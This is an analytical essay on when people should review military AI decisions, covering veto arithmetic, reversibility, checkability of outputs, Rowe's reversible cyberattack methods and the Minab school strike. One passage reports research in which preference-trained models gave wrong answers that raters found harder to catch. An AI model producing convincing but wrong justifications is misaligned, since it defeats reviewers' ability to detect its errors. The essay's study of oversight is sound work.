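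Some soldiers instead favor human advice over a machine's. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

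Distrusting the machine doesn't make someone a good reviewer, because a person who rejects many proposals will stop some bad strikes by chance, along with many good ones. The reviewer's value depends on how many sound strikes they cancel for every wrong one they stop, and on how bad it is to cancel a sound strike compared with allowing a wrong one.

### How a veto can add errors and still reduce harm

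A veto lets a human stop a machine's proposed action but not start another. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 950 are sound and 50 are wrong, perhaps because the target is a civilian car. A reviewer stops 20 of the wrong strikes, but also 38 of the sound ones.

The reviewer still lets 30 wrong strikes go ahead and blocks 38 sound ones, for a total of 68 errors. Without the reviewer there would have been 50. Almost two thirds of the vetoes were mistakes, and a force that judged the reviewer only by the number of errors would remove the veto.

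But the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Let H be the harm from a wrong strike and C the harm from cancelling a sound one. The reviewer prevents 20H and causes 38C, so the veto reduces total harm if

20H > 38C, or H/C > 1.9.

If making a wrong strike is three times as bad as cancelling a sound one, adding the reviewer, who is less accurate than the machine, reduces the total harm from 150 units to 128, even though the number of errors rises.

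The time spent on review also counts against it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a general rule for checking a machine's reading of documents, which is that review is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. In the strike example, the harm from review includes both the cancelled sound strikes and the delay. If the delay from reviewing all 1,000 proposals does as much harm as cancelling ten more sound strikes, the break-even ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.4.

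If a wrong strike is more than 19 times as bad as a cancelled sound one, using the machine alone does more harm than carrying out no strikes, because it proposes only 19 sound strikes for each wrong one. The reviewer raises that limit to about 30, so between 19 and 30 the force can justify the strikes only with the reviewer. A ratio above that would be a reason not to use the machine at all.

The case for the veto weakens as the machine improves. The table assumes that the reviewer still stops 40% of the wrong strikes and 4% of the sound ones.

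| Wrong strikes per 1,000 proposed | Wrong strikes stopped | Sound strikes cancelled | Ratio above which the veto reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8 | 39 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 20 |

If automation bias makes the reviewer check a better machine less carefully, the ratio rises faster. If there were 20 wrong strikes and the reviewer stopped only 20% of them, the ratio would be 9.8.

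A force could also make the machine more cautious. Suppose its flags are as informative as in the earlier example, where 100 flagged cases contained 25 of the 50 errors. A force that automatically cancels every flagged strike then loses 75 sound ones, or three for each wrong one, compared with 1.9 for the reviewer. But it stops five more wrong strikes than the reviewer does, so if a wrong strike is more than 7.4 times as bad as a cancelled sound one, automatic cancellation does less harm than the human veto. The reviewer should therefore be compared with the machine at its most cautious sensible setting. The reviewer is most useful for errors that the machine makes with high confidence, which a person might catch with information the machine lacks, such as a phone call from a patrol near the target.

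Few people may be good at spotting a machine's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it. In the strike example, a reviewer who vetoed at random would cancel 19 sound strikes for each wrong one. A force that wants a useful veto should therefore test its reviewers on recorded cases and choose those who can tell wrong proposals from sound ones.

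The harm done by a wrong shot, relative to a wrong veto, also varies with the task. If a warship's gun fires at debris, it wastes ammunition, but vetoing a shot at a real missile may let the missile destroy the ship. A veto with the same success rate would do far more harm than good here.

### Tests for an allocation criterion

The criteria proposed for keeping people involved have to pass two tests.

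A criterion is *defensible* if it gives a reason for human involvement that still holds when the human is less accurate than the machine, and if that reason is strong enough to justify the accuracy the force loses. In a UK government note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote that human cognition is better suited to uncertainty, where people can decide creatively and from experience. That reason fails once a machine handles uncertainty better. A general's preference for working with people would still hold, since it doesn't depend on accuracy, but it could not justify extra deaths. The veto in the strike example is defensible because it prevents more harm than the extra errors cause.

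A criterion is *usable* if a force can assess it in advance, it separates some tasks from others, and it is hard to argue away under pressure. "Involve a person whenever the machine is about to make a mistake" is not usable because no one knows in advance when that will be. A rule that puts a person on every task is easy to apply, but it spreads human attention so thinly that reviewers are likely to approve the machine's output without scrutiny.

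Pressure is the hardest condition to meet, because it usually pushes people to accept the machine's answer. According to War on the Rocks (2026), institutions that reward tempo and apparent certainty come to treat judgement as friction. Officers may also have personal reasons to defer to the machine. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* points out that a commander who trusts their own experience and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. A rule that requires human review "when the stakes are high" won't last long under such pressure, since a hurried staff can always decide that the stakes are ordinary. A rule that requires review of any strike within 500 metres of a hospital is harder to argue with, because the staff can only dispute the distance.

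By these standards, the veto is only partly usable. A force can measure in advance how many wrong and sound strikes a reviewer stops, although the enemy's actions may change those numbers. The force also needs at least a rough idea of how much worse a wrong strike is than cancelling a sound one. That depends on the action, especially on whether anyone can repair the damage.

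## Whether the action can be undone

A force that jams the wrong radio can switch the jammer off, but if it bombs the wrong house, nobody can bring back the people inside. Many people conclude that machines may take actions that can be undone, and that people should decide on the rest. Because this rule doesn't refer to accuracy, it might seem to still apply once machines decide better than people.

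### What counts as reversible

Reversibility is how fully, how fast and with what resources someone can undo the effects of an action. The US military already rates non-lethal weapons this way. *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), a Department of Defense instruction, defines reversibility as the ability to return a target to "its pre-engagement functionality", usually measured by the time and effort that recovery takes. For human targets, developers judge it by the medical care needed, estimating how likely a weapon is to cause an injury that requires more than the first aid a victim or comrade can give. Under a Department of Defense directive (2013), non-lethal weapons need only have "relatively reversible effects", since any weapon that can stop a person will occasionally kill someone.

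It also matters who can undo the effect. If a force blows up a bridge, enemy engineers may rebuild it in a month, but the force itself can't. If the force encrypts an enemy database, it can restore the data in minutes, but the enemy may never be able to.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how severe its effects are. Firing a warning flare is irreversible but trivial, while an hour's power cut at a hospital may kill someone even though the power is easy to restore. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reversibility and severity separately in its scheme for handing tasks to AI agents, and calls for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

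Being able to undo an action is different from being able to abort it. Aborting reduces the number of mistakes that take effect, and undoing reduces the harm from those that do. A headquarters can recall a bomber until it drops its bombs, but it can't undo the bombing. A cyberattack may be impossible to stop once it starts but easy to undo afterwards.

### Expected loss

The case for treating irreversible actions differently is that "reversibility converts an error into a cost", as Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, put it. Ghanem was writing about software security, and ranked reversibility first among five criteria for how far to automate an action. The average loss per action is

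p[(1 − q)H + qC],

where p is the error rate, q is the chance that somebody catches an error and undoes it, H is the full harm from an error that stands, and C is the cost of undoing one.

Suppose H is 100, C is 5, and somebody catches and undoes 90% of errors. The average loss per error is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. If nobody can undo errors, it is 100. The table compares a machine that is wrong 2% of the time with a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

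| | Machine's loss per action | Person's loss per action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversible (q = 0.9) | 0.29 | 0.725 | 0.435 |
| Irreversible (q = 0) | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The machine does better in both cases, and its advantage is almost seven times larger when the action is irreversible. So irreversibility by itself makes it more important to let whichever is more accurate decide, though most people conclude the opposite.

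Irreversibility does justify more care before acting, whether a person or a machine decides. Suppose a second check would catch half of the machine's errors but take time and effort worth 0.5 per action. The check is worth doing for the irreversible action, where it saves 1, but not for the reversible one, where it saves 0.145.

The checker should be likely to notice the machine's errors, but it doesn't have to be a person. Ghanem warns that two systems built from similar data tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the machine gets 2% of actions wrong, and the checker misses 30% of errors that testers have planted at random but 80% of the machine's own. The force might expect 0.6% of actions to go wrong despite the check, but 1.6% would. A person may have different blind spots from the machine, but Ghanem notes that people judge less independently if they read the machine's answer before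 forming a view. A different kind of sensor might work as well as a person.

The table assumes that somebody catches the machine's errors as often as the person's. That may be false if, for instance, the machine acts too fast for anyone to follow. If somebody catches and undoes 90% of the person's errors but fewer than about 67% of the machine's, the person does less harm. The person has this advantage only when the action is reversible, because otherwise nobody can undo the errors of either.

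### When nobody knows the machine's error rate

In practice, the machine's 2% error rate in the table would also be an estimate from tests, which may be badly wrong in a new place or against a new enemy. Suppose a force thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 2%, and a 10% chance that conditions have changed so much that it is 40%. The expected rate is then 5.8%, slightly worse than the person's 5%, so the person should decide.

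This is a good argument, but it belongs to capability-based allocation rather than adding a new criterion. A force that reasons this way still gives the task to whichever it expects to make fewer errors, the person or the machine. The argument also favours the person for reversible actions, since the same error rates apply.

Irreversibility also makes it harder for the force to learn the machine's true error rate. With jamming, the force can let the machine work, correct its mistakes and count them. In a trial of lethal strikes, each mistake does its full harm, and the force may never hear of some of them because nobody can visit the site.

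A force can learn some of this on a test range. If a machine gets 59 test cases right in a row, the force can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 5%. A force can usually run enough tests for this, but more tests of the same kind won't show how the machine performs in unfamiliar conditions.

Neither the machine's error rate nor the person's is known in a new place. But if a particular machine still tends to fail outright there, as British planners expected in 2018, its worst case is worse than the person's, and the force should allow for that.

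The worst case can matter even when the machine is better on average. Suppose the chance of the 40% error rate is only 5%. Over 1,000 strikes, the force should then expect 39 wrong ones from the machine and 50 from the person, but there is still a 5% chance that the machine will get about 400 wrong. A commander could reasonably prefer the person, and Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases of this kind. Unlike the argument from expected error rates, this argument gives a reason to use a person who is probably less accurate.

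A force can usually take an easier precaution, though, by starting small. If it pauses after 50 strikes to assess the results, it will find about one mistake if the machine is working as tested and about 20 if it isn't. It can then stop using the machine, even though it can't undo the strikes it has made. The person is therefore most valuable where a force can't assess the results, or where one mistake would be a catastrophe.

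### The value of waiting

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm either want to keep their options open while they learn more, or fear losing something that nothing else can replace, such as a species.

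A human life is irreplaceable, and that may be a reason for a person to decide whether to take it. But that reason comes from what is lost rather than from the permanence of the action. Destroying an empty fuel tank is also permanent, yet few people would insist that a person make that decision.

The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD guide *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains when it is worth delaying a decision to keep options open. There must be uncertainty, an irreversible action, and a chance to learn something during the delay. The main example is a forest that a government could clear for farming now or leave standing until it knows what the forest is worth.

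The same reasoning applies to a strike. Suppose a building is 90% likely to be an arms store and 10% likely to be a shelter. Hitting the store is worth 100, and hitting the shelter does 600 of harm. Striking now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average. If the force waits an hour for a drone to look inside, the enemy will have moved some of the weapons, and hitting the store will be worth only 80. But the force will know what the building is and won't strike a shelter, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average, 42 more than striking now.

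If the drone can't see inside, the delay brings no benefit. The force strikes an hour later knowing no more than before, and the average value falls from 30 to 12. OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. Under a rule that delays every irreversible act, the force therefore also needs to ask what it expects to learn in the meantime.

None of this requires a person. Software can postpone a strike and request another drone pass, and it may wait longer than a staff whose commander rewards speed. A person adds something if they can use the hour to find out what the machine can't.

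### Cyber effects that the attacker can undo

Cyber operations are the main case in which researchers have tried to build reversibility into an attack. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, described four methods:

- The attacker encrypts data or programs and later decrypts them.
- The attacker scrambles a system according to a recorded plan. If the plan was to swap two blocks of code, add 13 to every byte and put two extra bytes on the end, the attacker deletes the two bytes, subtracts 13 and swaps the blocks back.
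- The attacker intercepts messages and stores them for later delivery. This can be selective, for instance by holding back orders to enemy units while letting their reports through.
- The attacker makes a working system display false error messages, and eventually tells the victim the truth.

States have reasons to want cyberattacks to be reversible. Max Smeets, a cybersecurity researcher then at Stanford, argued in *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (C4ISRNET, 2018) that reversibility helps with coercion, because the attacker can offer to give the data back, much as a ransomware gang does. It also leaves more legal room, since the attacker can repair collateral damage. Rowe and three colleagues suggested that irreversible cyberattacks might one day count as unjustified force if a reversible method was easily available.

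Rowe gives several reasons why q is lower in practice than the word "reversible" suggests. The victim may disconnect the system, so the attacker can't reach it to repair it, or load the wrong backups, leaving a mixture of software that no longer works and that the attacker can't restore as planned. Undoing an attack also takes time. During Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, the hackers had coordinated their attacks mainly in advance, and Rowe thought the attacks would have continued for some time even if Georgia had surrendered.

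A cyberattack can do permanent harm even if the affected system is later restored. If a computer that controls a hospital respirator stops for ten minutes, restoring it cannot undo the harm to the patient. Victims may also continue to distrust a system after it works again. Smeets accepted that they might abandon it altogether, in which case the effect would be much the same as if the attacker had bombed it. Carvelli noted in *Joint Force Quarterly* that planners struggle to understand the second- and third-order effects of a cyberattack before they launch it.

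The best-known recent example is weak evidence that reversal works. In January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power while US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*, unnamed US officials told *The New York Times* that hackers had cut the power and restored it within minutes, though some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured went without power for up to three days. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reported physical damage to at least three substations, including what looked like bullet holes, and the experts it interviewed thought this damage alone could explain the outages. If both accounts are partly right, a planner could have correctly rated the cyberattack as reversible and still have been unable to restore power quickly everywhere.

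Rowe proposed having a neutral body such as the United Nations hold the decryption key. This would raise q, because the victim's recovery would not depend on the attacker's goodwill. But Rowe also worried that reversible attacks might encourage attackers by reducing the downsides of attacking. Similarly, a force that lets machines take any reversible action may take many more such actions, and the leftover harm from each one adds up.

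### Jamming, revealing a position and killing

Jamming comes closest to being fully reversible. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, calls the interference "completely reversible" in its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, because reception returns when the jammer stops. But clocks that relied on the signal may have drifted, and schedules may have slipped. Operators on the wrong frequency can also jam their own side. If they block a patrol's call for help, switching off the jammer does not undo the delay.

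A jammer also gives away its own position by transmitting, as does a ship that switches on its radar. The crew can switch the radar off, but the enemy keeps whatever it has learned. The ship can regain its concealment by moving. After an hour at 30 knots, it could be anywhere in about 2,800 square nautical miles of open sea. A buried command post can't move, so one careless transmission may expose it for the rest of the war. Transmitting is therefore fairly reversible for the ship but irreversible for the command post, and software that controls transmissions needs to account for this difference.

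A lethal strike can't be undone for anyone it kills. That justifies a second check, a delay if the force can learn something during it, and a reversible step first where one exists. At a checkpoint, for example, a barrier across the road should come before a machine gun. Irreversibility doesn't justify replacing a more accurate decider with a less accurate one, because killing the people in the wrong car is just as irreversible whether a person or a machine chose it.

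### When holding fire is irreversible too

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*. The crew didn't fire at them, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Neither crew could undo its mistake, although the *Stark* crew's mistake was a failure to act.

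The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where a government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens while it waits. Delay isn't a safe default in such cases, and its value depends on how the two losses compare.

Suppose a ship detects an approaching object that is 80% likely to be a missile and 20% likely to be an airliner. If the ship fires now, it has a 90% chance of stopping a missile. Waiting ten seconds would reveal what the object is, but would reduce that chance to 50%. Let S be the harm from a hit on the ship and A the harm from shooting down an airliner. The expected harm is 0.2A + 0.08S from firing now and 0.4S from waiting. The ship should therefore fire now unless shooting down an airliner is more than 1.6 times as bad as a hit on the ship.

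When a ship has seconds to decide whether to fire on a possible threat, both firing and waiting can do irreversible harm, so irreversibility can't settle whether a person or a machine should decide. That depends on how accurately each can identify the target in the time available. A rule that sent every irreversible action to a person would delay firing every time, and the delay would sometimes lose the ship.

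People can still make earlier decisions, such as when to put the ship's guns into automatic mode. They may have hours to make that decision, and they can reverse it. Ghanem recommends this kind of advance permission for software that must act at machine speed, but would generally limit it to reversible actions. That limit makes sense for software that blocks suspicious logins. On a warship, it would rule out automatic defence against missiles, unless the crew relied on the exception in Ghanem's detailed rules for cases where an independent check on the action is available.

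### How a planner would rate an action

An action can have several effects, so a planner should rate how reversible each one is. For each effect, the planner estimates how much will recover, how long that will take, what it will cost and who can bring it about. The least reversible effect that matters should then decide how the force treats the action.

| Action | What remains after someone undoes it | Who can undo it | Reversibility |
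|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a radio link | Missed messages, drifting clocks, the enemy's knowledge of where the jammer was | The force, at once | High, unless lives depend on the link |
| Encrypting a supply database | Late deliveries, distrust of the system | The force, while it still has access | Medium, and falling with time |
| Switching on a radar | The enemy's knowledge of where it was | The force, by moving the radar | High for a ship, low for a bunker |
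| Lethal strike | The deaths | Nobody | None |
| Holding fire against a missile | The damage and deaths if it hits | Nobody | None |

The planner should count an action as reversible only if somebody has tested reversing it. Ghanem would let software disconnect a live server without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and has worked in a test. An effect that ends unless someone renews it is better still, because the force then doesn't depend on anybody noticing a mistake. Ghanem's example is a block on network traffic that expires by itself, and a jammer with a 20-minute timer would work the same way.

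Planners can do most of this before an operation. The main weakness is that a hurried staff can interpret "temporary" too broadly. Just Security raised the question of what the legal consequences are if a temporary loss of function lasts for weeks or months. A force can avoid much of this argument by setting a time limit in advance, for instance by treating any effect on a civilian network that lasts more than six hours as irreversible. It also has to reassess whether actions are reversible during the operation. If the enemy unplugs the encrypted database on the second day, an action that the planner rated as reversible has become permanent, and any permission for the machine to repeat it should lapse.

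## Whether the machine's output can be checked

A second check before an irreversible action is worthwhile only if the checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Verifiability is how reliably and easily somebody can check an output without relying on the system that produced it. It is a promising criterion for allocating tasks because checking is often easier than deciding. For example, an officer might need a day to plan a raid by 12 aircraft and still produce a worse plan than the software, but could see within minutes that the software's plan leaves one aircraft without enough fuel to get home.

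Verifiability differs from explainability, which is whether anyone can say how the machine reached its output. A person can check that a planned route avoids a no-fly zone without knowing how the route planner works. A scoring rule that adds points for a lorry parked near a barracks is easy to explain, but knowing the rule doesn't reveal what is in the lorry. Predictable machines can be hard to check too. An anti-personnel mine reliably explodes when someone steps on it, but the explosion doesn't show whether that person is a soldier. Trust is an attitude of the user, so people can trust a machine even when they can't check its output.

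### Checking before, afterwards and in advance

A reviewer can check a single output before the force acts on it, and only this kind of check can save the people at that target.

Analysts can also check results afterwards, which is how a force learns a machine's error rate in real conditions. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, but a force that says its software spares civilians needs figures like these as evidence. Analysts sometimes cannot tell even afterwards whether a decision was right. If a ship shoots down an aircraft that seems about to attack, nobody finds out what the pilot would have done.

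The remaining option is to certify a class of uses in advance. Testers try the machine on many cases of one kind, and the force then lets it act on such cases without reviewing each one. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed this for weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in Technology and Society. She objected that the "meaningful human control" many campaigners demand over each attack often makes people step in at the last moment and short of time, when they are most likely to fail. In 1994, people were in full control when the pilots of US F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

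Cummings would replace control with "meaningful human certification". At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. At the design layer, engineers must show that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and hit that target. Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. For targets that move or appear without warning, a weapon would have to prove significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and Cummings did not expect computer vision to meet that standard soon. If a weapon ever did, Cummings argued, forces would be obliged to use it.

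Automatic air defences already work in a similar way. Summers (2026) notes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that they act only within narrow limits that a person has set in advance.

Certifying a machine takes many more tests when errors must be rare. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Testers may also have to start again when the developer changes the software.

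### When checking is easier than deciding

Suppose software proposes an order in which an aircraft should visit ten sites. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, but to check that the proposed one is feasible, a navigator only has to add up its 11 legs and calculate the fuel. If the legs total 900 nautical miles and the aircraft burns 12 kg of fuel per mile, it will burn 10,800 kg. The crew must also land with 1,500 kg to spare, so the flight requires 12,300 kg. An aircraft that holds 11,500 kg can't fly that route.

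Range and airspace limits work the same way, because they are written down and somebody can compare the plan with them. Checking the weapon's sensor against the weather report would also have caught the mistake in DASH 2, when the software proposed an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

These checks show that a plan is possible, but not that it is the best one. Proving that no shorter route exists may take as much searching as finding the route did. If the software reports that no route avoids the enemy's radars, the navigator has no route to check.

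A judgement of hostile intent is hard to check. If software classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, the checker has the same course, speed and radio silence to go on, and must make the judgement again from the beginning. A sailor may still be able to check parts of it by looking up whether an airline has a flight scheduled there, or by calling the pilot on another frequency. These checks help but don't settle the matter, because a pilot with a broken radio would not answer either.

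A planner should rate how easily each part of an output can be checked. In a strike proposal, anyone can compare the coordinates with a map and read the date on a photograph. The claim that people in the photograph are preparing an attack is much harder to check, and a single confidence score for the whole proposal hides this difference.

### Explanations that let people verify

When outputs are hard to check, developers often offer explanations as a remedy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

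Suppose a program reports whether there is a way through a maze, and a person must accept or reject the report. If the program answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The person then needs to solve only the mazes that the program got wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone. This can work even if the person is much worse at mazes than the program, because checking a path takes less skill than finding one.

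Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show which features weighed most in the machine's answer, for instance by highlighting the words that led it to label a review fake. Someone who reads the highlights still doesn't know whether a real customer wrote the review. Fok and Weld accept that a faithful account of the machine's reasoning can help engineers debug it, but think faithfulness hardly matters to a person who has to decide a single case.

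Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the machine's explanation let people verify its answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five the person and the machine together beat either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, and in those three people also got the gain from seeing the machine's answer and confidence score without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

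Later experiments mostly support the theory. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations were not enough for people to notice when the AI was wrong. Displaying the AI's confidence worked better, which fits the theory less well because a confidence score doesn't let people verify the answer.

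*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages from the source documents with explanations by a language model as aids for checking an AI's answers. Both made checking faster without making it less accurate overall, but the explanations made people more inclined to accept answers that the AI had synthesised. The paper relates this to older research on automation, in which machines that gather information tend to help people, but machines that make the decision leave them less able to detect errors.

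Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether better models give reasons that are easier to check. They divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without seeing the model's reasons. They then showed raters the reasons, measured their accuracy in each group, and averaged the four results to get a score. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will score only 50%, because they misjudge every answer in the two groups of wrong answers.

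Across seven models and five sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mostly because of their wrong answers. With one small model, raters caught 71.7% of the most deceptive wrong answers before the developers trained it on people's preferences, and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent. Rewording the reasons or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence didn't help raters, but new information did, such as an outside fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem.

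The raters in these tests were AI models, which agreed only moderately with the 19 students who judged a sample of the answers. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the model's reasons and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Quiz questions are also very different from targeting decisions. But if the result holds for targeting, a reviewer who relies on the machine's own reasons will catch a smaller share of its errors as it improves, even if automation bias gets no worse. In a targeting tool, a recent, dated photograph of the building would help the reviewer more than a paragraph on why the building looks like an arms store.

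### Why a checker needs different data

In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings attributes the error partly to faulty maps and partly to a review process that failed to catch it. Reviewers who work from a faulty map will usually confirm whatever mistake it caused.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. In five cases the software has misread an accurate record, and in the other 15 the record is out of date. A reviewer who reads the same records catches four of the five misreadings but none of the outdated entries. A second reviewer, who looks only at recent photographs, carelessly misses 10 of the 20 errors.

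| Who checks | Misreadings left | Outdated records left | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| One careful reviewer with the same records | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Two careful reviewers with the same records | 0.2 | 15 | 15.2 |
| One careless reviewer with recent photographs | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The second careful reviewer adds almost nothing, and a hundred more would still leave the 15 outdated records. The careless reviewer does the most good. This is true whether the reviewers are people or programs, so a force that wants independent checks has to find out where each checker's data come from. That may be getting harder. In Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, comments on a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship. She says AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment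 while seeing much less of where the data came from.

### How much time checking takes

Two of the tools in DASH 2 each generated about 6,000 options in an hour. If checking each option takes two minutes, 200 people would have to work without a break to keep up with one tool.

In practice the staff wouldn't need to check every option, because the options were for about 20 problems and a commander will use only one for each. If software first discards every plan that breaks a fuel, range or airspace limit and then ranks the rest, the staff can check the top three for each problem in two person-hours. If the ranking is wrong, the force gets a worse plan than it could have had, which is usually less serious than getting one it can't carry out.

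This saving disappears when the force intends to act on every output. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war against Iran, with help from Palantir's targeting and command software, the Maven Smart System. Checking 1,000 targets for two minutes each takes 33 person-hours. A small team could manage that, but two minutes is barely enough to reread the record. If an analyst needs half an hour to find and study a recent image, the list takes 500 person-hours, or 63 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

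Buildings don't move, so analysts can check them before a war starts. Checking 13,000 fixed sites once a year, at half an hour each, takes 6,500 hours, or about four full-time analysts. Even if each check took five times as long, 20 people could do it. Checks on mobile missile launchers are much harder to spread over time, because the launchers move and a week-old check is worthless.

### The Minab school strike

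On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 teachers. President Trump blamed Iran, but ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that the US military's investigation pointed to US responsibility.

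The school was next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard. Yet US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two sources in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Another source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the target list labeled the building a factory.

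There had been several warnings. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reports that an analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019, but that staff kept revalidating the school as a military target. CNN's sources said that two target databases carried warnings that the information needed updating before use. Under pressure to supply targets quickly, analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many lower-priority entries unchanged. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

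How much Maven contributed to the strike is less clear. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Hudson (2026) wrote in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that it supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes. Maven worked with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to find points of interest for intelligence officers. But officials told The New York Times that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. In October Keating still called Maven's role an open question, but thought somebody had probably fed outdated data into the system. If so, better pattern recognition would not have prevented the strike, because the software would have correctly analyzed a false record.

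According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces had also normally checked multiple intelligence sources, consulted teams that advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirmed before approval that the target was lawful. Some of the capacity for these checks has since been lost. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

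The check after the strike also stalled. Analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. Cohen's sources said commanders never ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command received that investigation's report in April and still had not released it in July. It also restricted access to the interviews, though they could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

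Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, Keating reported. This will help if the software looks for newer images or does not rely on old entries. If it only rereads the same record, it will find the same factory. Some targeting experts prefer an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person looking into any mismatch, according to The Decoder. That would bring in different data at very little cost.

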